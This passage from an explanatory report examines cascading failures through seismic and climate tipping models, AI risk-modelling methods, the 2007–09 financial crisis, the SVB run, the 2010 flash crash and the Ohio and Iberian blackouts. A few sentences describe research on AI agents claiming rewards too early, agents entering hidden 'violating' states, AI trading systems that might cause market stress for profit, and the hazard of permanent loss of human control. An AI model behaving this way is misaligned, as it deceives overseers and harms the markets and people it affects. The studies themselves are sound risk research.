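Webster's basic model assumes that each wait is independent of the others and of when it begins. Webster points out that this assumption fails for cancer if the tissue around a tumour changes over a patient's life, and shows that the risk can then rise with an even higher power of time. The problem is worse for AI, because the abilities of attackers and defenders change within months.

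### Events that set off more events

The models so far have a fixed list of possible failures. Earthquakes need a different approach, because one earthquake can set off many aftershocks, each of which can set off more. Seismologists describe them with a *self-exciting point process*, in which each event briefly raises the rate of others:

λ(t) = μ + g(t − t₁) + g(t − t₂) + …

Here λ(t) is the rate at time t, μ is the background rate, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past events. The function g is the extra rate that an event causes, which fades over time. The total area under g is the branching ratio n.

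The average size of a cascade follows from n alone. The first event triggers n others on average, each of those triggers n more, and so on. If n is below 1, the total, including the first event, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

That is 2 events at n = 0.5 and 10 at n = 0.9. As n approaches 1, the average grows without limit, and at n = 1 the formula fails because it divides by zero. Above 1, the cascade has some chance of never ending. A real cascade would eventually run out of things to affect, but the formula could not predict its size by then.

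The average can mislead even when n is below 1. If n is 0.9 and the number of events each one triggers follows the usual Poisson distribution, 41% of initial events trigger nothing. The average of 10 events per cascade comes from a minority of very long cascades. Someone who had watched only a few short ones could easily conclude that the process was harmless.

Slower recovery also makes cascades larger. Suppose each successful cyberattack raises the rate of further attacks by three a year, and the effect fades over an average of two months. Then n is 3 × 1/6, or 0.5. If defenders take longer to fix the weakness and the effect fades over an average of 3.6 months, n is 0.9 and the average cascade is five times as large. Models of bank contagion and blackouts use related ideas, but their results also depend on which bank or power line fails first.

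Estimating n requires a long, dated record of similar events, and even with a good record the estimate can be wrong. If attacks cluster because a new hacking tool has just appeared, a model with a constant background rate will treat some of them as triggered by earlier attacks and overestimate n. The attacks share a cause, so stopping one would not prevent the others.

### Domino, two-phase and joint cascades

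Climate scientists study systems that change little under growing pressure until they pass a threshold and *tip* into a different state. Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, found that researchers were using "tipping cascade" for several different things, some of which involved no causal link. To separate them, they modelled two simple systems that can each push the other towards its threshold. The second system, for example, follows the equation

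dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + x₂ + c₂ + ½d(x₁ + 1)

The states x₁ and x₂ are near −1 before tipping and near +1 afterwards. The outside pressure on the second system is c₂, and d is how strongly the first system pushes the second. Without that push, the second system tips when c₂ exceeds about 0.385.

Klose and colleagues slowly raised the pressure on the first system until it tipped, and repeated this with different fixed pressures on the second. They found three patterns:

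- In a *two-phase cascade*, the second system moves closer to its threshold when the first tips, but settles there. It tips only if the pressure on the first system keeps rising.
- In a *domino cascade*, the first system's tipping is enough to tip the second, with no further pressure.
- In a *joint cascade*, the second system is already so close to its threshold that the two tip almost together, and an observer can't tell which went first.

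A simplified version, in which only the first system pushes the second (with strength d = 0.2), shows how close together these patterns are. When the first system tips, its push on the second grows from about 0.04 to 0.22. The second system then tips immediately if c₂ is above about 0.17, and almost at the same time as the first if c₂ is close to 0.34. If c₂ is slightly below 0.17, the second system does not tip until the pressure on the first rises further. A small difference in c₂ therefore determines whether there is time to intervene.

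Limiting the pressure after the first system tips can prevent the rest of a two-phase cascade, while a domino cascade can hardly be stopped once it has started. A system close to its threshold usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is a possible warning. In a two-phase cascade, researchers could look for this warning in the second system after the first has tipped, though Klose and colleagues found a similar change in cases where no second tipping followed. In a domino cascade, there is no clear interval between the two tippings in which to look.

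Real cases are harder to classify. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) gives the rapid loss of about half the coral cover on Caribbean reefs as a possible joint cascade, but adds that random disturbances affecting several places at once can make a domino cascade look like a joint one. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether a cascade has to be causal. The definition used here requires causation, so two systems that tip one after the other only because the same pressure is rising on both have a common cause and are not a cascade.

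These labels could be hard to apply to AI. For instance, two industries might lose essential skills one after the other as they automate. Predicting whether halting automation after the first loss would save the second would require knowing whether each industry had a threshold and, if so, how close it was to reaching it.

### How AI risk modellers use these tools

Touzet and colleagues recommend first drawing the causal pathways with event or fault trees, then estimating probabilities with methods that allow for dependence, such as Bayesian networks. They suggest Markov chains for processes in which each step depends on the last. Much published work covers only the first stage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, for example, maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe without assigning probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*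 (2025) gives a method for tracing chains forwards from an AI system's features and backwards from a harm. Touzet and colleagues note that it uses broad likelihood bands because there is little data on new kinds of event.

The most detailed quantitative attempt comes from the research organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) considered Markov models but rejected them because they need many states and rates that people seldom observe. They chose a static Bayesian network covering one year. This is reasonable for estimating the yearly damage from a familiar type of cyberattack, but it leaves out changes during the year, including recovery. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

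*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An attack succeeds only if every step does, and the chance of each step depends on the previous step and on the hardest test problem the attackers' AI can solve. The steps in the calculation need not be in the same order as in the attack. If attackers repeat a step, such as moving from one computer to another, a single probability covers all the repetitions. The models therefore account for some dependence between steps but include little information about their order or duration.

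Experts checked the figures for attacks without AI, which came mainly from past incidents and published statistics. To test this process, the SaferAI team secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it gave to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot errors in a familiar field.

Estimating the effect of AI was harder. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number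 of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Given these gaps, the totals are better for finding disagreements than for forecasting losses, and the researchers present them that way.

When there are neither incidents nor suitable experts to draw on, modellers can use probability distributions from comparable processes until data on AI become available. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) demonstrates this on a delivery business with three stages (forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them), using a Markov chain to model how failures carry over from one stage to the next. Many processes are similar enough to a warehouse to supply these distributions, but no comparable process would show how quickly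 people could recover if an AI system escaped human control.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no agreement on which type of model suits which AI risk. They also report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which they consider rarely justified. Dropping this assumption takes a lot of work, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

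Models that include time mostly concern a single AI system. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain in which an AI agent can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic. In one example, a warehouse robot receives corrupted sensor data and may hit something before a safety mechanism stops it. The chance of catastrophe within three quarters of a second is 51% with the safety controls and about 77% in the baseline case. Weakening detection or response raises the danger most. As in the society with three states, the outcome depends on whether catastrophe or recovery comes first, but on a far shorter timescale. Experts assigned the values, and nobody has calibrated them against real robots, so the 51% applies only to the example.

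In two other models, the rate of irreversible events can change over time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), an agent can switch between a benign state and a "violating" one that observers can't see directly. The rate of irreversible events, such as completed bank transfers, depends on this hidden state. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard rate for a permanent loss of human control over AI can rise as AI becomes more capable. The earlier formula for a window still applies if hw is replaced by the rate added up over the whole period, so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.39. The formula holds for any pattern of rates, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers them.

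Researchers have measured rates for some much smaller events. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes two studies that used tens of thousands of recorded runs by AI agents. The agents had to wait for a delayed reward, and the researchers estimated the chance at each step that an agent would claim it too early. Both studies tracked only that outcome. To estimate something like c/(c + r) for an AI agent, researchers would need to record at least two competing outcomes, such as causing harm and being stopped, at every attempt. The statistical method for this exists, but developers and testers seldom keep detailed enough records.

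## Cascades in financial history

Finance has the records that AI risk modellers lack. Banks report their debts, exchanges record the time of each trade to the millisecond, and governments usually order an inquiry after a crisis. Inquiries into three American crises describe cascades that moved at very different speeds. The crisis of 2007 to 2009 spread over many months, the run on Silicon Valley Bank took days, and the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 lasted about half an hour.

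A bank's *capital* is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, so it is the largest loss the bank can take and still repay everyone. But a bank with capital left can still fail if people demand more cash than it can raise that day.

### Default, forced sales and runs

Losses can spread between firms through unpaid debts. Suppose firm A fails and firm B loses 20 as a result. B has capital of 15, so it falls 5 short on its debt to firm C. C has capital of 4, so it falls 1 short on its debt to firm D. D has capital of 10 and survives.

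| Firm | Loss it takes | Capital | Shortfall it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 0 |

If C had held one more unit of capital before the loss arrived, the chain would have ended there. C's owners would have lost everything, but C would have paid D in full.

The total loss is 20 either way, so unpaid debts alone pass a loss along without making it larger. Real bankruptcies add to the loss, because lawyers cost money and buyers pay less for the assets of a closed firm. If the bankruptcies of B and C each destroyed a further 3, C would lose 8 instead of 5, and D would lose 7 instead of 1. C would then need four extra units of capital to survive, instead of one.

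Banks often lend to each other in circles, so that what C can pay depends on D and what D can pay depends on C. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe showed how to settle all such debts together in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001). Each firm pays what it owes or what it has, whichever is smaller:

pᵢ = min(Lᵢ, eᵢ + π₁ᵢp₁ + π₂ᵢp₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the total that firm i pays, Lᵢ is the total it owes, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, and πⱼᵢ is the share of firm j's payments that goes to firm i. If B owes C 50 but has only 45 left after A's default, B pays 45. To solve the network, a modeller assumes that everyone pays in full, finds the firms that can't, lowers their payments and repeats until no more firms default. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and is unique under mild conditions. The rounds are steps in the calculation and don't correspond to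 periods of time, so the model shows which firms would bring down which others but not how long anyone would have to intervene.

Extra links between banks can make a network safer or more dangerous. Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and has lent 20 in equal amounts to other banks, which repay nothing if they fail. If it has two borrowers, one default costs it 10 and it fails. If it has ten, it survives one default, which costs only 2, but three defaults cost 6 and make it fail, and its own failure may then hit many lenders. Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia simulated networks of this kind in *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2010). Densely linked networks usually absorbed the failure of a single bank, but on the rare occasions when failures spread, they brought down almost every bank. Shocks of the same size could have either result, depending on where they struck.

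A firm that sells assets in a hurry can also harm firms that have never lent it anything. Suppose a fund owns bonds worth 100, has capital of 4, and has promised its lenders to hold bonds worth no more than 25 times its capital. If the bonds fall by 1% to 99, its capital drops to 3 and it may hold only 75, so it has to sell 24. Its sales push the price down further, and every other owner of the same bonds takes a loss, which may force some of them to sell too. If each dollar of forced sales led to more than a dollar of further forced sales, the branching ratio would be above 1 and each round of selling would be larger than the last.

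In a bank run, depositors' fear that the bank will fail causes it to fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds loans that will pay 104 next year but would sell for only 90 today. If the depositors wait, the bank can pay them all. If they all withdraw today, the bank has to sell the loans and falls 10 short. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if the loans are good. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described this logic in 1983. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, but only for the people it covers.

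### The crisis of 2007 to 2009

The stress was a long build-up of debt, much of it very short-term. At the end of 2007 the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital and owed $383.6 billion, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital. It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, and its lenders could refuse to renew the loans any morning.

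The trigger was the fall in US house prices and the wave of defaults on *subprime* mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. This trigger looks too small to explain the damage that followed. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, put the subprime mortgages outstanding in 2007 at well under $1 trillion. He noted that world stock markets sometimes lose more in a day than these loans lost in the whole crisis. The fall of internet shares a few years earlier had wiped out more than $8 trillion of paper wealth, and only a mild recession followed.

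Bernanke's explanation is that many kinds of investor shared the losses on internet shares, while the mortgage losses fell heavily on a few indebted firms at the centre of the financial system. If he is right, the size of the first shock does not reliably predict the size of the cascade.

All the channels of contagion then operated together. Investment banks relied on *repo* loans, backed by securities they handed over as collateral. A lender might lend 95 against securities worth 100. If it became nervous and would lend only 80, the bank had to find the other 15 or sell assets. According to Bernanke, such sales lowered the price of the securities, which made lenders more nervous, so they lent even less or withdrew.

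Officials at first underestimated how far this could spread. When two Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed in June 2007, the Federal Reserve discussed the matter, but the funds seemed "relatively unique", though many others held the same kinds of asset. On 11 March 2008 it announced a programme that, as its lawyer Baxter (2010) later testified, let large dealers borrow securities in place of mortgage-backed ones that had become hard to trade. Within days Bear Stearns was out of cash, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with the central bank's help. The worst weeks came that autumn:

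| 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 September | The government takes control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| 15 September | The investment bank Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy |
| 16 September | A money market fund holding Lehman's debt can no longer repay investors in full, and the Federal Reserve agrees to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion |
| 19 September | The Treasury announces a guarantee for money market funds |
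| 25 September | Washington Mutual fails, the largest US bank ever to do so |
| 3 October | Congress authorises $700 billion for a rescue fund |

Crane Data, a publisher of news on money market funds, reproduces Bernanke's explanation of what connected Lehman with the carmaker General Motors. Lehman's default caused losses at the Reserve Primary Fund, which held Lehman's short-term debt. Investors then rushed to withdraw money from other money market funds. Those funds were major buyers of the short-term debt that ordinary companies issue, so General Motors found it harder to borrow.

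For the crisis as a whole, a cascade is harder to separate from a common cause. Many of the firms that failed had bought similar mortgage assets, and some would have failed even if Lehman had survived. But there is evidence that the failures also affected each other. Lehman's treasurer told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the fall of Bear Stearns had brought on Lehman's "first real financing difficulties" since the crisis began. Bernanke told the commission that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions were at risk of failing within a week or two that autumn.

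The government stopped the panic by backing most of the financial system. *Crisis and Response*, a history by the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, reports that the agency's emergency guarantees covered almost $350 billion of debt and more than $800 billion of deposits at their height. It also reports that the guarantee for money market funds covered a further $3.5 trillion, and that the Federal Reserve's balance sheet doubled to about $2 trillion in the six weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy. The government used about $245 billion of the rescue fund to provide capital to financial firms. In spring 2009 supervisors tested whether the largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and Bernanke attributes much of the return of confidence to the published results.

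Because these measures overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed. The commission thought some of the government's decisions had made things worse. Officials rescued Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then rescued AIG, which left investors unsure whether the government would rescue the next failing firm.

The direct cost of the rescue was smaller than the sums involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* (2018) found that the programmes' gains exceeded their losses by tens of billions of dollars, although that figure is not adjusted for the time value of money. Households recovered far more slowly than the markets. By the time the commission reported in early 2011, about four million families had lost their homes.

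### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and in 2022 the US benchmark rate rose from 0.25% to 4.5%.

By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than its accounts showed, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Accounting rules let SVB leave that loss out of its reported capital, which was $15.5 billion. More than 94% of the money deposited at the bank was above the insurance limit and therefore unprotected.

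An attempt to repair Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) triggered the run on it. On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and would raise $2 billion of new capital. The same day another Californian bank, Silvergate, announced it was closing. SVB's customers began to discuss on social media whether their bank was solvent. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion and requested another $100 billion for the next day. Together, these sums were about 86% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

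Supervisors had seen the danger but responded more slowly than the crisis developed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its own review, says that examiners identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They issued a formal finding in November 2022 and planned to lower the bank's rating, but SVB failed before they completed the downgrade.

SVB's hidden losses nearly equalled its capital, so a rumour alone did not bring it down. The evidence for contagion comes from other banks. In *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) looked for sudden outflows in records of large payments between banks. They defined a run as a day on which a bank's net payments were more than five standard deviations below normal, and found that 22 banks had at least one. Five banks had runs on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March,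 with two banks counted on both days. Only two banks failed in the episode, so a count of failures would miss most of the runs.

The banks that suffered runs had, on average, less capital, less cash and more uninsured deposits than the others. But the two groups overlapped heavily. For example, at least a quarter of the banks in each held less than 2% of their assets in cash. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that part of the pattern cannot be predicted. An official trying to protect the next bank to suffer a run would often have picked the wrong one.

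On Sunday 12 March the authorities closed Signature Bank in New York. The Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) promised that every depositor at both failed banks would get all their money, insured or not. The Fed also offered other banks emergency loans. Nineteen banks still had runs the next day, but the abnormal outflows stopped on Tuesday. The promise and the loans came at the same time, so we can't tell from the payment records which mattered more.

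Unlike in 2008, few banks that lost deposits had to sell assets in a hurry. Almost all of them borrowed instead, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-sponsored lenders. Cipriani and colleagues found that three quarters ended the week with more cash than they started with. By avoiding hurried sales, the banks largely closed one channel through which their trouble could have spread to others. Borrowing did not save First Republic, a Californian bank with large losses of its own, which held on for seven weeks before failing on 1 May.

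### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek government debt had been pushing share prices down all day, and many buyers had left the market. This stress had lasted only hours. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the two US market regulators, spent nearly five months investigating what followed. Their findings of 30 September 2010, included in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, focus on the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. The value of standing offers to buy the contract had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. in New York.

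At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started an automated programme to sell 75,000 of the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the programme sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

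The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Duffy (2010), head of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told the Senate that at the end of the fall the contract dropped 12.75 points, or just over 1%, in about half a second. For less than a millisecond, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was 26 times its usual size. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

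Individual shares were still falling. Many automated traders had switched off, and some of the offers left in the market were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges. Less than two minutes later, while the futures were recovering, CME Group recorded a trade in Accenture at one cent. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at 60% or more above or below the shares' earlier prices.

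The trigger is still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London who had placed large orders that day that he did not intend to complete. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed. With so few buyers, the market could probably have fallen after any of several shocks.

### Buying time

A trading halt gives people time to check whether the news justifies the fall in price. CME Group (2010) credited the five-second pause with giving buyers time to return, and urged regulators to require something similar on every exchange. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but this is a single case, and CME had an interest in praising its own system. Accenture's fall also shows that slowing trading on one exchange can move the selling to another. US regulators have since introduced pauses in individual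 shares that apply on all exchanges at once.

Halts can also make a fall worse. Someone who expects the market to close may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the closure. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. One example comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the rule's fourth day, the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about a minute. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Prices might have fallen sharply that day without the rule, but *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that such a rule can make the market more likely to reach its threshold.

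American evidence on trading halts is more favourable. Falls in share prices triggered 15-minute market-wide halts on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The design of a halt may matter as much as the decision to have one, since the American limits were further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%, and a market reopening after one halt was not about to trigger the next.

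Emergency lending also gives banks time, by removing the need to sell assets. In 2023 a Federal Reserve programme lent against government-backed bonds at their face value, for up to a year. A bank holding a bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $85 could borrow $100 against it and pay its depositors without taking the $15 loss. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability* page describes this as the programme's purpose. Lending passed $60 billion by the end of March 2023 and reached more than $165 billion around the turn of the year, with 1,804 borrowers in all, according to the ABA Banking Journal. That peak overstates the need, because by late 2023 banks could profit by borrowing from the programme and depositing the money at the Federal Reserve. New lending stopped on 11 March 2024, and banks had repaid every loan by 31 March 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025).

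Lending can't restore money that a bank has lost, which is why the rescuers of 2008 also had to supply capital. Lending may also encourage the next crisis if banks take more risks because they expect a rescue. In the earlier model of a strained society, where the chance of catastrophe is c/(c + r), a halt or a loan helps by lowering c for a while, but somebody still has to use that time to recover.

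### Would AI make the next crisis faster?

Several authorities have considered whether AI will strengthen these channels. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, that firms relying on similar models or data might take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. It added that trading systems could learn that they profit from market stress and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, had listed correlated trading among the main dangers in 2024. Its follow-up report of October 2025 found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data. Both bodies were describing possible crises, not ones that AI had already caused.

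Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025) that AI could make small market disturbances rarer but severe crises faster. A bank's AI system may find it best to buy after small shocks, which steadies the market, but to sell before everyone else once a crisis looks likely. A rescue agreed over a weekend, as in 2008 and 2023, might then come too late, so they suggest that central banks prepare lending that starts automatically.

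Experiments on whether AI traders would act alike give mixed results. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve (2025) had language models repeat a classic laboratory test of *herding*, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* reports that the models herded less than people had, but could be led to herd when copying others was profitable and the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* studied trading agents and found that the more capable models' errors were more alike.

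These findings are compatible, because traders who never look at each other will still sell together if they read the same news and make the same mistake. Rules against copying would not prevent this, since the sales have a common cause. Neither experiment measured what happens when AI systems trade real money under pressure, with people and other firms' systems on the other side of the trades.

### How far the comparison goes

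AI trading systems can pass on financial shocks directly, so the history applies to them with little adjustment. For most other AI risks the history is an analogy, and the clearing model transfers least well. That model works because losses and capital are both measured in dollars. In the earlier example of a cyberattack followed by an outbreak, the health system can absorb some of the damage, but nobody can subtract lost computer records from hospital beds. Without a common unit, an analyst can draw the same chain from A to D but can't calculate where it stops.

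Financial trouble can spread quickly through prices, but prices can also recover quickly. The companies whose shares collapsed on 6 May 2010 had the same factories and customers half an hour later, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Nobody can undo an infection or return a stolen AI model to its owner's sole control. A five-second pause would be much less useful against such harms unless it came before the damage.

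The largest difference between finance and other fields is that finance has a lender of last resort. Bernanke describes central banks as the only institutions able to increase the total amount of ready money in the system, and they can do it in an afternoon. No institution can create trained nurses or spare transformers that quickly. Other fields have to build up such reserves in advance, so C's extra unit of capital is a better model for them than the rescues of 2008. A run is also easier to stop than most disasters, such as pandemics, because it depends on belief, and a credible promise of money can sometimes end it before anyone spends the money.

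Even within finance, good data have not made cascades easy to predict. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) models countries as a network linked by trade, in which each country passes part of its loss to its partners. One adjustable number sets how much is passed on. With that number fitted to the 2007 to 2009 crisis, and the known loss in the United States as the starting point, the model accounted for about two thirds of the variation in other countries' losses (R² = 0.66).

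That is a respectable result for such a simple model, but Gajewski and colleagues assume that a global cascade is already under way and estimate only its size. They left out countries that gained during the crisis, because in their model every country loses. They acknowledge that the model would fail for Russia's financial crisis of 2014, which did not spread worldwide. For a hypothetical war in which India and Pakistan each lost 37.5% of their output, a combined $1.74 trillion, the median estimate of the worldwide loss is $4.4 trillion. The model can't estimate how likely such a war is or predict whether the damage would spread.

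Bernanke's comparison of mortgages with internet shares suggests that forecasters of AI risk, who have even less evidence, could start by finding out who would bear the loss, how much they could absorb and how soon they would have to act. They could then ask how large the first shock might be.

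## Cascades in power grids, plants and software

When a transmission line in a power grid fails, its power moves immediately to the remaining lines, which fail too if they can't carry the extra load. Instruments across the grid record the time of each failure to a fraction of a second, so investigators can work out how long people had to stop a cascade and what they did in that time.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

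The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without electricity, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the lines around Cleveland and Akron.

Operators in a control room can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they rely on alarms. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. Nothing warned the operators, so for over an hour they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly switched off, but the operators had no alarm for it and didn't follow up. The computer running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but the stalled program moved across too, and the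 backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms were still frozen.

Four major lines then *tripped* (switched off automatically). The loss of the last one, between Sammis and Star, started the uncontrolled spread.

| Time (nearest minute) | Event | Minutes left before the uncontrolled spread |
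|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm software stalls | 112 |
| 15:06 | Harding-Chamberlin line trips | 60 |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper line trips | 34 |
| 15:42 | Star-South Canton line trips | 24 |
| 15:45 | Operators begin to recognise an emergency | 21 |
| 16:06 | Sammis-Star line trips | 0 |

The first three failures had a common cause, since each line touched a tree that had grown too tall. The first line was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so overloading can't explain its failure. But the failures were also linked, because each loss pushed more power through the remaining lines, and a line that carries more current heats up, expands and sags. The second line was at 88% of its rating when it hit a tree, and the third was at 93%. The task force blames the trees but says sagging may have contributed. Overloading mattered more for the smaller lines in the area, sixteen of which eventually failed.

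Even well-informed operators would have struggled to keep up. Reliability rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes after the first loss to secure its grid against another, but the second line failed after 26. Operators usually relieved an overloaded line by changing the power sales scheduled between companies, which took 30 to 60 minutes to work. A neighbouring utility asked for this at 15:35 to protect the third line, which failed less than seven minutes later.

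Only *load-shedding* (deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest) was fast enough. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have averted the wider blackout. That blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 40 times as much. Acting earlier would have required smaller cuts. But FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding, and operators who believed the grid was healthy had no reason to cut power to part of a city.

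A *relay*, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, disconnected the Sammis-Star line in response to high current and low voltage, although the line was only overloaded and had not touched a tree. Relays on many other lines soon did the same, and each one protected its own line by moving the load to the next. Another major line failed three minutes after Sammis-Star, and one more failed seven seconds later. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down. The task force wrote that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started".

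This cascade stopped without human intervention. The voltage swings weakened with distance, and dense high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. Broken connections also limited the damage. Most of New England, for example, kept its power because it separated from the failing grid with enough generation of its own.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout left people even less time. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind. Many lines in Spain were lightly loaded, and the voltage rose until protective equipment disconnected the generators, whereas in Ohio lines had carried too much power and the voltage had fallen.

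ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives several reasons why the voltage was hard to hold down. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators had to switch on *shunt reactors*, which lower the voltage, by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when swings in the grid pulled the voltage down. The measures that calmed those swings then pushed the voltage up, though it stayed within its limits. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

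In the minute before the cascade, small wind and solar plants with a combined output of 208 megawatts dropped out. The energy news site Enlit, quoting the panel's earlier factual report, said the reasons were unknown. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and cut off 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected around Badajoz, and within about another second, 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces. Many of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. The final collapse came at 12:33:23, according to Enlit, 26 seconds after the transformer tripped.

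Spain and Portugal both had the automatic load-shedding that FirstEnergy lacked and that could have stopped the collapse in Ohio. It switched on but could not stop the collapse in Spain and Portugal, because it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, so the load-shedding may even have made things slightly worse in Spain.

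The stress on the grid had built up over years. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, describes a system that once relied on large power stations, whose normal operation steadied the grid. Wind and solar power grew quickly, while demand, storage and the adaptation of the network lagged behind. More demand in the middle of the day would have put more load on the lines and made the voltage more stable.

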